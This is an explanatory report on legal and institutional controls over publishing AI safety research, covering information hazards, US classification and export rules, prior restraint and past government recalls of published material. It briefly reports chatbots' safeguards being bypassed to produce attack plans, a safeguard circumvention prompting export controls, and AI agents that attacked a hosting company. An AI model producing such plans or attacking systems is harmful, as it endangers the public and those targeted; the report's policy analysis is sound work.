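# Restricting AI Safety Research Before and After Publication: Precedents, Failures and the Case Against Retroactive Control

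## What does it mean to restrict research before or after publication?

A restriction on research publication is any measure that limits who may read a finding, or when. Governments impose some restrictions by law. Universities, companies, journals and online archives impose others through policy, and researchers often withhold parts of their own work. Restrictions are harder to impose after publication. A manager who asks for a section to be cut from a draft is dealing with a document that perhaps ten people have seen, while an agency that wants the same section removed a month after release has to deal with every copy. Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have argued over both situations for decades. The argument in AI is more recent, and much of it concerns safety research because safety researchers deliberately look for dangers.

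In this report, AI safety research means four kinds of work. Capability tests measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as writing working attack code. Vulnerability findings show that a safeguard fails, for instance that a certain style of prompt gets around a model's refusals. Alignment methods are meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Incident reports reconstruct what went wrong in a real case. For example, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reviews new evidence on how OpenAI's agents worked together before they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

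An invented paper will help to show how the controls work. Three university researchers test whether a popular chatbot can guide an untrained person through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and they find that it can. Their paper reports how often it succeeded and explains how they got past the chatbot's refusals. With it comes a folder of prompts, transcripts and scoring code. The example is not far-fetched. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. (The GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

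### Fact, method and artefact

Nothing in the invented paper is false, so the usual complaint against harmful publications, that they mislead people, does not apply. The standard term for this kind of problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom did not try to establish how common such harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling a paper an information hazard is not by itself a reason to suppress it.

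Bostrom classified information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such details, since merely showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, sometimes makes others more likely to try to copy it.

Bostrom's idea hazard covers both the news that something can happen and a rough outline of how, but separating the two helps when studying controls. In the invented paper, the fact is that the chatbot can help a novice, the method is how the researchers got it to do so, and the artefact is the folder, which a person can use without understanding much of it. In other papers the artefact might be a dataset or a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing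 power run it.

Some of these parts are harder to contain than others. The fact fits in a headline. The method takes a few pages, and a competent reader can reconstruct it from memory. The artefact has to be stored on a server, and if few people have downloaded it, deleting it may still limit its spread.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) divides research outputs into basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools, and argues that different outputs help different people. Leaving out the code makes a paper harder for an unskilled attacker to use, but publication often prompts other researchers to do the work that makes the finding easier to use again. The people who gain most from a publication are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the finding but could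 not have made it themselves.

Another of Bostrom's categories, the attention hazard, matters for everything after publication. An attention hazard exists when merely pointing at an idea adds risk, even though the idea is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and drawing attention to one saves him the search. Clumsy suppression can draw that attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright that Bostrom thought rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

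### Why one paper helps attackers and defenders

The chatbot's developer would want to read the invented paper as much as any attacker would, because it contains evidence that the refusals fail and the information needed to repair them. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, whether publication does more good than harm depends on whether attackers would have found this information anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders already had it. It also depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether a good one exists, and how much effort and money it would take to put in place.

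Software flaws are well suited to disclosure because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that openness probably improves security less in AI than in computer security. They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

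For the invented paper, much depends on where the model runs. If it runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can change it for every user at once. If people have already downloaded the weights, the developer can't repair their copies, and a description of the flaw stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs the old version. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing with the text generators of 2019 in mind, so their list of questions remains more useful than any general verdict about AI could.

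### The controls and their names

In pre-publication review, someone who can delay, change or stop a paper or report checks it before release. The reviewer may be a manager at an AI company, or a government office that reads the manuscripts of people who once had access to classified information.

A government classifies information by marking it as secret. In the United States, Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for doing so. An authorised official must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall within a listed category, such as scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. The condition about ownership and control makes the order hard to apply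 to AI, where companies and universities do most of the research. The order also prohibits classifying basic research unless it clearly relates to national security.

Retroactive classification means marking information as secret after it has become public. Reclassification is the narrower case in which the information was once secret and the government then declassified and released it. No government is publicly known to have formally classified an AI safety paper after it was published.

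A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, on the US government's govinfo site, describes two ways an order can come about. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the head of the interested agency need only notify the Commissioner of Patents that publication might harm national security. If it has no such interest, the Commissioner shows the application to the defence agencies when he or she thinks publication might be harmful, and any of those agencies can trigger the order. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, and the Commissioner can renew it for up to a year at a time. The owner may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. An inventor who publishes despite the order risks losing the invention and any claim for compensation.

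Export controls require a licence before someone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or, in some cases, shares them with a foreigner at home. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, export controls stop applying to most unclassified technology once the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* also lists published patent applications as exempt, unless a secrecy order covers them.

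The remaining controls need no government. Withdrawal means that an author, publisher or host removes published material without classifying it. Staged release means publishing in steps, with an assessment between them. OpenAI made the term familiar in AI in 2019, when it initially withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. Under managed access, the paper is public but only vetted applicants receive sensitive data or code. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a loose version involving Grover, a fake-news generator that a University of Washington team built to study the threat. For some months, researchers had to email the team for the larger weights, before the team released them to everyone. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

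| Control | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-publication review | An employer, a funder, or an agency that holds a nondisclosure agreement | Authors who work for the reviewer or have signed its terms | Before release |
| Classification | An authorised government official | Mainly officials, contractors, grantees and others with access to government secrets | Normally before release |
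| Retroactive classification | An authorised government official | Mainly the same people; its force over other readers is a legal question | After release |
| Secrecy order | The Commissioner of Patents, usually at a defence agency's request | The inventor and the owner of the application | After filing, before the patent office publishes |
| Export control | In the US, chiefly the Commerce Department | Anyone who would send a controlled item abroad or share it with a foreigner | Mostly before publication; for some artefacts, afterwards too |
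| Withdrawal | The author, publisher or host | The host's own copy, and nobody else's | After release |
| Staged release | The developer or authors | The developer or authors; outsiders wait | Between one step of release and the next |
| Managed access | The authors or whoever stores the data | Applicants who accept the terms | From publication onwards |
| Coordinated disclosure | The finder of a flaw, often by agreement with the vendor | The finder, mostly by custom | Between discovery and publication |

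### From idea to mirror copy

At the idea stage, the three researchers answer to their university and whoever pays them. If they had a federal grant, Obama's order would also require them to protect any work they believed needed classification and send it to the relevant agency, which would have 30 days to decide whether to classify it. If they had run the same experiment at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the results could have been secret from the start. The centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), has agreements with AI companies that allow tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

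At the draft stage, the authors can still treat the fact, the method and the artefact separately. They write to the chatbot's developer and agree to delay publication while it fixes the refusals. They cut the most effective prompts from the paper and put the transcripts under managed access. Such restrictions are not especially unusual. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) notes that AI researchers often do not choose the most open form of release even by default. It adds that AI, compared with biotechnology and computer security, lacked established procedures and institutions for making the choice. A company would probably add an internal approval step at this stage. A secrecy order is unlikely, since few people patent an evaluation, though the inventors of an alignment method might seek a patent.

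Government review of a model before release is separate from review of a paper. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which developers give agencies access to advanced models 30 days before other organisations. The order rules out its use to create mandatory pre-clearance, and the three researchers could ignore the scheme because it concerns models.

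Then the authors post a preprint, a version that goes online before peer review or without it. They can delete the paper until the preprint server arXiv announces it. After that, they can withdraw it but not delete it. *Withdrawing an article*, an arXiv help page, explains that a withdrawal adds a new version with a notice and a reason, while the earlier versions stay available in full. Another help page, *Submission Version Availability*, describes each public version as a permanent part of the scientific record. The biology servers follow much the same policy, with an exception for extraordinary circumstances, according to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023).

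Export controls may stop applying to a paper before it appears. Under the eCFR rule, a manuscript counts as published when its authors send it to journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, provided they intend it to become public if accepted. Datasets and algorithms can also qualify. The exceptions cover two kinds of artefact: some encryption software, and files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm.

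In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to extend export controls to AI models already in use. Its letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, called this use of the powers unprecedented and noted that a customer had already sued. Press reports traced the letter to a warning that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. Officials responded to this safety finding by restricting the models, but did not restrict the finding itself. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on July 1 that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

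The preprint may have been public for months by the time conference reviewers read the invented paper. They can reject the paper or ask for changes to the official version, but they cannot make the preprint private. Press coverage then spreads the fact to people who would never open the paper, which creates the attention hazard.

An official who dislikes the coverage might simply ask for silence, which has worked inside government. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports. At their direction, CAISI had already taken down an announcement about work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. It was still not publishing its research in November, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Neither account describes a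 formal act of classification. An instruction was enough because CAISI's staff work for the administration, whereas the three university researchers could refuse one.

Meanwhile, readers have saved the paper to their own drives, reposted it on other sites and copied the code. Withdrawing the paper doesn't remove these copies. Even for documents the government once kept secret, Obama's order allows reclassification after an authorised release only if, among other things, officials can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Officials can realistically do that for a box of paper files in an archive reading room, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a preprint that strangers have been downloading for a week.

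## Can a government lawfully classify work that is already public?

The US government can classify its own work after publishing it, and federal agencies have done so with several reports. No general law lets it classify a university preprint, though nuclear weapons data are an important exception. It is harder to say whether the government can legally restrict readers who already have a copy and never promised to keep it secret.

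### What the classification order permits

Executive Order 13526, the Obama order that sets the conditions for classifying information, was still in force in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system. ISOO (2026) cited the order as its authority in a 17 August notice on appeals, and in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, the office's director described the order as the source of the classification rules. ISOO's published list of notices ran to 4 November and included no replacement for the order.

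The order defines "information" as something the government owns, produces or controls, so the definition excludes a finding that three professors made with their own money, however dangerous it is. Subject matter is rarely an obstacle to classification. The listed categories include scientific and technological matters, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. An agency's test of whether a chatbot helps people make a pathogen would probably fit more than one of them.

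The exclusion for basic research with no clear link to national security offers limited protection, and the order does not define basic research. Alignment theory has a better claim to the exclusion than capability tests do. For example, a study of why neural networks learn some concepts before others would probably qualify, but a measurement of how well a model writes attack code probably would not.

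Officials also may not classify information to hide a violation of law or to prevent embarrassment. If they significantly doubt that information needs to be secret, they must leave it unclassified, but nobody can enforce this rule in court.

Reclassification has stricter conditions. The head of the agency must personally approve it in writing, document by document, as necessary to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage" to national security. Officials must be reasonably able to recover the information, and they must promptly report the decision to the National Security Advisor and the director of ISOO. If the document has been available to readers at the National Archives, the Archivist suspends access while ISOO's director decides.

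Jonathan Abel's *Do You Have to Keep the Government's Secrets?* (2015) examines what counts as recovering a released document. Under the regulations behind the order, officials must know most of the people who hold the document and be able to contact them, and the document must not spread further. For material on a government website, they must consider how often people opened it and whether anyone copied or publicised it. Abel concluded that the test is unworkable online because nobody can tell how far a document has spread. If officials applied it honestly, most AI papers would fail it within a day of release.

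Abel also found two ways around the test. One applies when an agency publishes a report that it never classified and then classifies it later. This counts as an original classification, so neither the recovery condition nor the duty to report applies. The US Agency for International Development did this with a report on fraud at Kabul Bank, which it classified two months after release while the report was still available online. Bill Leonard, a former director of ISOO, told Abel that such a step might be "very dumb" but that the order did not prohibit it. Agencies normally publish AI test reports without ever classifying them, so an official who wanted to classify one later could avoid the stricter conditions.

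Agencies have also argued that a mistaken release was not made "under proper authority", so the order's restrictions on reclassification don't apply to it. Abel thought this dubious, because Reagan's officials had defended reclassification to Congress in 1982 as a way to correct such mistakes.

Presidents set these rules and can change them without asking Congress. Carter banned reclassification in 1978, Reagan allowed it, Clinton restored the ban, and George W. Bush lifted it. The next president could ban reclassification again or drop the recovery condition.

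Challenging a classification may take so long that a test of a particular chatbot would be mainly of historical interest by the time the challenge was decided. A member of the public can request a declassification review, and the agency has a year to make its first decision. If it misses that deadline, the requester can appeal to a panel of senior officials, but under the procedure that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) set out in August, the panel may send the case back to the agency for up to another year.

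### Laws that reach private researchers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It applies regardless of who owns the information, so a physicist who works out a bomb design on her own has produced Restricted Data, under the doctrine that such information is born secret. Abel notes that the doctrine extends even to information the government has itself disclosed. The doctrine's constitutional standing is uncertain because its best-known test, the 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*, ended before an appeal court could rule.

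AI researchers could fall under the Act by accident. If the three researchers behind the invented paper had asked their chatbot about nuclear weapons and it had answered correctly, their saved transcripts might contain Restricted Data, even though a machine wrote the answers and none of the researchers has ever held a clearance. Their finding that the chatbot failed to refuse would probably not be Restricted Data, so they could still report it.

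The Invention Secrecy Act, which authorizes secrecy orders, also binds private people. Someone who knows of an order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission can go to prison for up to two years. Abel cites the Act as a law that can make public information secret, but it works only through a patent application. If researchers publish their work and never file an application, the Commissioner of Patents cannot issue an order.

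Publication usually ends export control, so an official who wants to restrict something already public must first narrow the exclusion for published information. The existing exceptions to that exclusion cover some encryption software and firearm files, which machines can use, but do not restrict written explanations. The government could try a similar exception for model weights, but the developers who publish them would almost certainly challenge it as unconstitutional.

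### Prior restraint

The US First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it occurs. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing classified documents about the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

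The doctrine of prior restraint still applies after a paper is published. An injunction against reposting the paper forbids future speech, so the government would face the same test as before publication and would have to explain what harm another copy could do.

Judges have been more tolerant of punishment after publication. In their separate opinions in the 1971 case, a majority of the justices seemed to accept that prosecutors could charge journalists for publishing the documents that the Court would not suppress. Those remarks did not decide the case, but supporters of prosecution have relied on them since.

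### Could prosecutors charge someone who already has a copy?

The regulations direct officials to brief people without security clearances about "their obligation not to disclose" a reclassified document, and to ask them to sign an acknowledgement. Abel found no stated authority for this obligation. Publishing a classified document is not in itself a crime. Prosecutors would probably turn to the Espionage Act, which protects information relating to the national defence. Its most relevant clause makes it a crime for a person who holds such information without authority to wilfully pass it on or refuse to hand it over to the government, with reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

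Defence lawyers could argue that the clause mentions communicating and delivering but not publishing, though scholars dispute whether Congress meant to leave publication out. The Supreme Court has required bad faith, which is hard to prove against a researcher who wants to warn people. A more basic defence is that the Act covers only information the government has kept secret. In 1945 a federal appeal court reversed the Espionage Act conviction of a man who had reported to Nazi Germany on American industry, because he had used only public sources.

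The government's case would also be weaker if it had released the work itself. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, a sheriff's office left a rape victim's name in a report by mistake, and a newspaper printed it despite a sign in the press room warning that state law prohibited publishing such names. The Supreme Court sided with the newspaper. Abel derives a disclosure principle from this and similar cases, under which officials who have released information can punish its republication only in extreme circumstances. Prosecutors would have to explain why an agency released such a dangerous document and how a conviction would make it secret again.

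Abel nevertheless concluded that a prosecution could succeed. In 2006 a judge allowed Espionage Act charges against two lobbyists who had no clearance and had received secrets from a State Department official, although the government later dropped the case. Virginia failed to stop a privacy campaigner from reposting Social Security numbers she had found in the state's online records, but the appeal judges did not accept that officials lose all control over whatever they release. In 2004 Colorado's highest court upheld an order that stopped seven news organisations from publishing court transcripts they had received in a misdirected email, reasoning that the transcripts were still private.

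These precedents support prosecution only in unusual circumstances. The Colorado case involved seven known recipients who had not yet published anything. Virginia lost partly because its own websites still displayed the numbers. An agency that deliberately posted an AI test report and let strangers copy it for a month could not claim that the release was accidental or that only a few people had the report. Abel's warning applies more strongly to someone who holds the only paper copy of a document that a clerk released by mistake.

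Abel found cases in which officials had threatened to prosecute people over such documents, but none in which they had done so. The law remains unsettled. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to an Espionage Act conspiracy, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the First Amendment protected him. The threat alone may be enough to deter people, since Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had been threatened along with a colleague, told Abel that nobody wants to be the person who finds out whether the threat is real.

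### Former officials and their contracts

Intelligence agencies also control publication by contract. Many of their employees agree to submit later writing for review, and the duty can last for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made him surrender his profits, though the book stayed on sale. The government had not claimed, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained classified information, but the Court held that breaking the agreement was enough.

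Five former officials later challenged the review system in *Edgar v. Haines*, complaining of vague standards and long delays. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2021, relying on *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Obama's order also excludes manuscripts under such review from its procedure for challenging classification decisions. A former intelligence analyst who now tests AI models may therefore need permission to publish a paper that a colleague could post freely.

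In a 1972 case about another former CIA officer, Victor Marchetti, the same appeal court held that the government could not use his secrecy agreement to stop him from publishing unclassified or officially disclosed information. It is less clear what a former official may repeat from a report that the government released and then classified.

### Would the First Amendment protect AI research?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, considered a law, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would let the government classify private AI research. They argue that Congress would have to pass it because agencies lack the power to create such a scheme. They expect the First Amendment to protect AI research, more firmly in universities than in companies. To defend the scheme, the government would have to persuade a court that AI posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

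Few safety papers would meet that standard. The danger in the invented paper depends on a reader obtaining the materials, following the chatbot's instructions competently and escaping notice. A judge could find that danger frightening but not immediate. The comparison with nuclear secrecy is also weak because Restricted Data covers a fairly well-defined part of physics and engineering, while a category broad enough to cover dangerous AI research might include much of computer science.

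Mark and Scher also argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They read the Bernstein encryption case as protecting source code that researchers write for one another, but not the object code that a machine runs. On that reading, weights look more like object code, because people can't follow an argument by reading billions of numbers. Mark and Scher concede that the case binds no court and that the law on software remains unsettled.

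In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that programs do not lose constitutional protection simply because their instructions require a computer. The court still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed. Courts might treat model weights the same way, giving them some protection but not enough to defeat a carefully drafted law. Weights can also be part of a scientific argument, because researchers who study a model's inner workings need them to check one another's claims.

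Prompts are even harder to classify as speech or tool. A prompt that gets around a chatbot's refusals is English that anyone can read, but it also makes a machine do something. The distinction between algorithms and weights does not settle how a court should treat such a prompt, yet prompts are probably what an official would most want to remove from the invented paper. The distinction is therefore more useful for laws on releasing models than for laws on publishing safety research.

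### One evaluation, four authors

Suppose an evaluation like the invented paper has been online for a month, with its prompts and transcripts. It contains no nuclear data, and its author has filed no patent application. The orders the US government could give depend on who wrote the evaluation.

If a federal employee wrote the report at CAISI, the government produced the information and can classify it. Since nobody had classified the report before, the agency could treat the decision as an original classification and ignore the recovery condition. It could delete its own copy, tell the employee to stop discussing the work, and punish disobedience with suspension, dismissal or loss of access to classified information. But it couldn't even send a copyright complaint to other websites that host copies, because official work by federal employees generally has no copyright in the United States.

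A contractor's evaluation can also be classified, because the contractor produced it for the government. Under eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, only a US official with written authority can make that decision, so the contractor's managers could not. Once the evaluation was classified, the government could require the contractor to protect it, and could cut off the contractor's access to classified work if it refused. If the contractor owns the copyright, it could demand that other sites remove their copies. The contract would determine whether the government could force the contractor to make that demand.

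If a company employee wrote the evaluation at the company's expense, the government could not classify it under Obama's order. The White House's June 2026 executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, did not change this. Its stated policy is to work "collaboratively with the private sector". However, it sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). An employee who learned secret results through that process could not lawfully put them in a paper.

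If the government could not lawfully classify a published paper, officials would have to ask the company that employs its author for help. The company could tell the author to withdraw the paper and could use its copyright against other sites that host copies. Officials could only try to persuade the company, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing views the government dislikes.

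The government has almost no power to give orders to an academic it does not fund. It cannot classify the findings because it does not own or control them, and the Espionage Act would be hard to apply because the government never kept them secret. Most export controls no longer cover the text once it is published. To remove the paper, officials would probably need a new statute and then an injunction that met the prior-restraint test. They could still call the university, and an anxious university might comply even if a court would refuse to order the removal.

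### The United Kingdom and China

British secrecy law also depends heavily on the author's position. The Official Secrets Act 1989 binds Crown servants and government contractors, so it applies to the staff of UK AISI. Staff outside the intelligence services generally commit an offence only if they make an unauthorised disclosure that is damaging and concerns a protected subject such as defence. Outsiders are at risk mainly when they pass on damaging information that an official leaked or gave them in confidence. An academic's own evaluation would normally fall outside the Act. The National Security Act 2023 covers a wider range of restricted information, but obtaining or disclosing that information is an offence only if the conduct has a purpose prejudicial to the United Kingdom and a link to a foreign power.

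British judges have also accepted that a government can lose its claim to secrecy once information is public. In 1988 the House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to stop newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher* because the book was already on sale around the world.

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, has no ownership condition like the American one. It covers secrets in science and technology and places a duty of secrecy on all citizens and organisations. Internet companies must stop transmitting suspected state secrets and delete them when the authorities require it, so officials can act directly against sites that host a paper. But the law defines a state secret as something that only a limited group may know. Rules that the state secrecy bureau issued in 2014 barred officials from classifying matters that were already lawfully public or whose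 spread they could no longer control.

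## What happened when governments tried to recall published material?

The best-documented attempts come from the United States. Since the 1970s, American officials have tried to stop or recover a magazine article, tens of thousands of archive records, a physicist's letter, maps and a war memoir. They often got physical copies back but seldom regained control of the information. They had more success silencing people who worked for the government.

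### The hydrogen bomb article, 1979

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, believed that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of safety about nuclear weapons. To prove it, he worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb without access to classified documents. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish it, but the government sued before the issue appeared. Its lawyers accepted that some of Morland's facts were public but argued that he had produced Restricted Data by putting them together.

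Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication of Morland's article on 9 March 1979 and granted a preliminary injunction on 28 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), he wrote that he did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because the work takes heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists, but he worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had not fully accounted for how neutrons from one fission cause others, and that nobody in the field spotted the mistake for about a year. He also took the fact that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb as a sign that Morland's information was hard to find. The small number of countries is weak evidence for this, since by Warren's own account a country also needs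 the industry.

Meanwhile, the government was discovering how much it had already released. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a highly sensitive weapons report in the public section of a library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Anyone could have read it since July 1975. Officials could take it off the shelf, but the library had kept no record of who had read or copied it. GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) traced the error to a programme that had declassified nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976. The programme took many short cuts, and some of its reviewers did not understand the subject. When officials rechecked one group of its documents, they found that reviewers had wrongly declassified about 6 per cent, according to GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons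 Design Documents* (1979).

Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, including Theodore Postol, who had given evidence for the magazine, then complained to a senator that the government's own court papers gave too much away. Officials classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied bomb design as a hobby, wrote his own account in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. A court barred a student paper in Berkeley from printing Hansen's letter. The *Press Connection* in Madison, which no order covered, printed it on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day.

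*The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, after the injunction had delayed it by about six months. The magazine's editor told *The Harvard Crimson* that the case had cost $150,000 in legal fees so far. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb, so it is hard to say what the delay achieved.

The lawsuit itself also did some damage. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, swore in an affidavit that Morland had described the basic principles of the weapon correctly. Before that, a foreign scientist could only guess whether an amateur had got it right. The House Committee on Government Operations later asked why officials had authenticated his work instead of giving their usual "no comment". The case also left the government with more secrets to protect. According to the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, when government lawyers asked the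 court to drop the injunction, they wrote that some of their own sealed filings were more sensitive than the article.

The Energy Department nevertheless told Congress that the law had been effective, because judges in both Wisconsin and California had enforced it. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) reproduces hearings in which Representative Paul McCloskey objected that the law had not suppressed the information. He asked a department lawyer, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law was a better weapon than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true". The Justice Department was then still considering criminal charges, which it never brought, and the Energy Department's witnesses cited that inquiry as a reason not to discuss the case with Congress.

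### The National Archives, 1999–2006

At the National Archives, officials removed far more material, and for years hardly anyone noticed. From 1999, reviewers from the CIA, the Air Force and other agencies searched the open shelves for records they thought the government should not have released. Archives staff cooperated, and their managers signed secret agreements with the CIA and the Air Force about how to conduct the reviews. The agencies denied that they were reclassifying anything. They argued that the records had stayed secret all along because nobody had properly declassified them (Federation of American Scientists, 2006).

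Matthew Aid, a researcher who studied intelligence agencies, noticed that records he had photocopied were no longer available. He wrote to the Archives in December 2005, and the *New York Times* published the story the following February. The head of the Archives stopped the withdrawals and asked for a full audit.

The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) counted ten efforts to withdraw records, which removed at least 25,315. The auditors examined a sample of 1,353 and concluded that 64 per cent contained information that still met the standards for secrecy, 24 per cent clearly should not have been withdrawn, and 12 per cent were questionable.

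The figure of 24 per cent does not account for how many records each effort removed. The Air Force had removed about 70 per cent of the records but supplied only 30 per cent of the sample, and the auditors judged 8 per cent of its withdrawals clearly wrong. For a set of State Department intelligence files that the CIA had reviewed, the share was 32 per cent. The auditors also judged it wrong to restrict any of the 134 records withdrawn by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, because the rules then banned reclassification whatever the records contained. Weighting each sampled effort by the number of records it removed lowers the clearly wrong share to about 12 per cent and raises the questionable share to about 17 per cent.

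However, the auditors' test was lenient. A record passed if any part of it met the standard, and many passed only because a CIA official's name appeared on the list of people who had received a copy. Abel reports that the withdrawn records included a 1962 telegram translating a Belgrade newspaper article about China's nuclear abilities, and a 1948 memo on whether winter weather would spoil a plan to drop propaganda on the Soviet bloc from balloons. The State Department had already printed the memo in its official history series. Aid estimated that at least 40 per cent of the documents the Air Force classified were available on commercial microfilm.

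The auditors warned that removing a record could make matters worse, because a fifty-year-old document has little obvious connection with present security until an agency singles it out. Archives staff had made this point at the time, but various agencies ignored it. The CIA seems to have understood the problem, because it also removed records that contained no secrets to disguise which ones it cared about. This may have confused foreign spies, but it also kept harmless historical records from the public.

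In 2005 the CIA found that a researcher had posted a collection of declassified documents online. Its reviewers searched about 50,000 pages at the Archives, in the series the documents came from, and had 254 records withdrawn. The audit mentions no attempt to remove the online copies. The CIA had itself properly declassified about 28 of the 254 records in response to earlier public requests, but neither its reviewers nor the Archives' staff had noticed.

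The agencies accepted temporary rules that required them to tell the public whenever they withdrew records. Until Aid complained, the recall had kept records from ordinary historians, though it could not have kept them from an intelligence service that had bought the microfilm. Some historians would have gone without the records for years, and most would not have known what to ask for.

### The missile defence critique, 2000

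By 2000 Theodore Postol was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a prominent critic of the planned national missile defence. He studied data from a 1997 flight test, which had become public through a lawsuit by a former engineer at the contractor TRW. He concluded that the system could not reliably tell a warhead from a decoy and that officials had concealed this. In May he set out his case in a letter to the White House, with technical attachments.

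The Pentagon disputed the analysis and classified the letter and its attachments. Postol answered that he had used only unclassified material. Journalists already had copies, and the order itself became news. The following year, Pentagon security officials pressed MIT to recover a related document from him, and he made that public too. Because he was willing to argue with the government in the newspapers, classifying his letter mainly drew more attention to his argument.

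Officials had more success inside the government. Also in 2000, the official who audited the missile programme gave Congress about fifty recommendations for better testing. Reporters discussed them, and they appeared in the *Congressional Record*. Four years later, as Abel recounts, a congressional subcommittee asked what had happened to the recommendations and learned that the Defense Department had classified them. Subcommittee members could no longer discuss them in open session, and the GAO could not publish a report on them. Representatives Henry Waxman and John Tierney complained that the classification would have "absolutely no effect" on what adversaries could find out.

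The FBI did much the same in 2004. Two years earlier, it had given Senate staff unclassified briefings about a translator's allegations of misconduct, and two senators had published letters based on them. After the translator sued, the Justice Department classified the briefings and told staff not to spread the information. "We don't even know what we can't talk about," a Senate aide complained. In both cases, a foreign government could still read the published material, but the people responsible for supervising the agencies could not freely discuss it, which made criticism harder.

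### Maps and water data after September 2001

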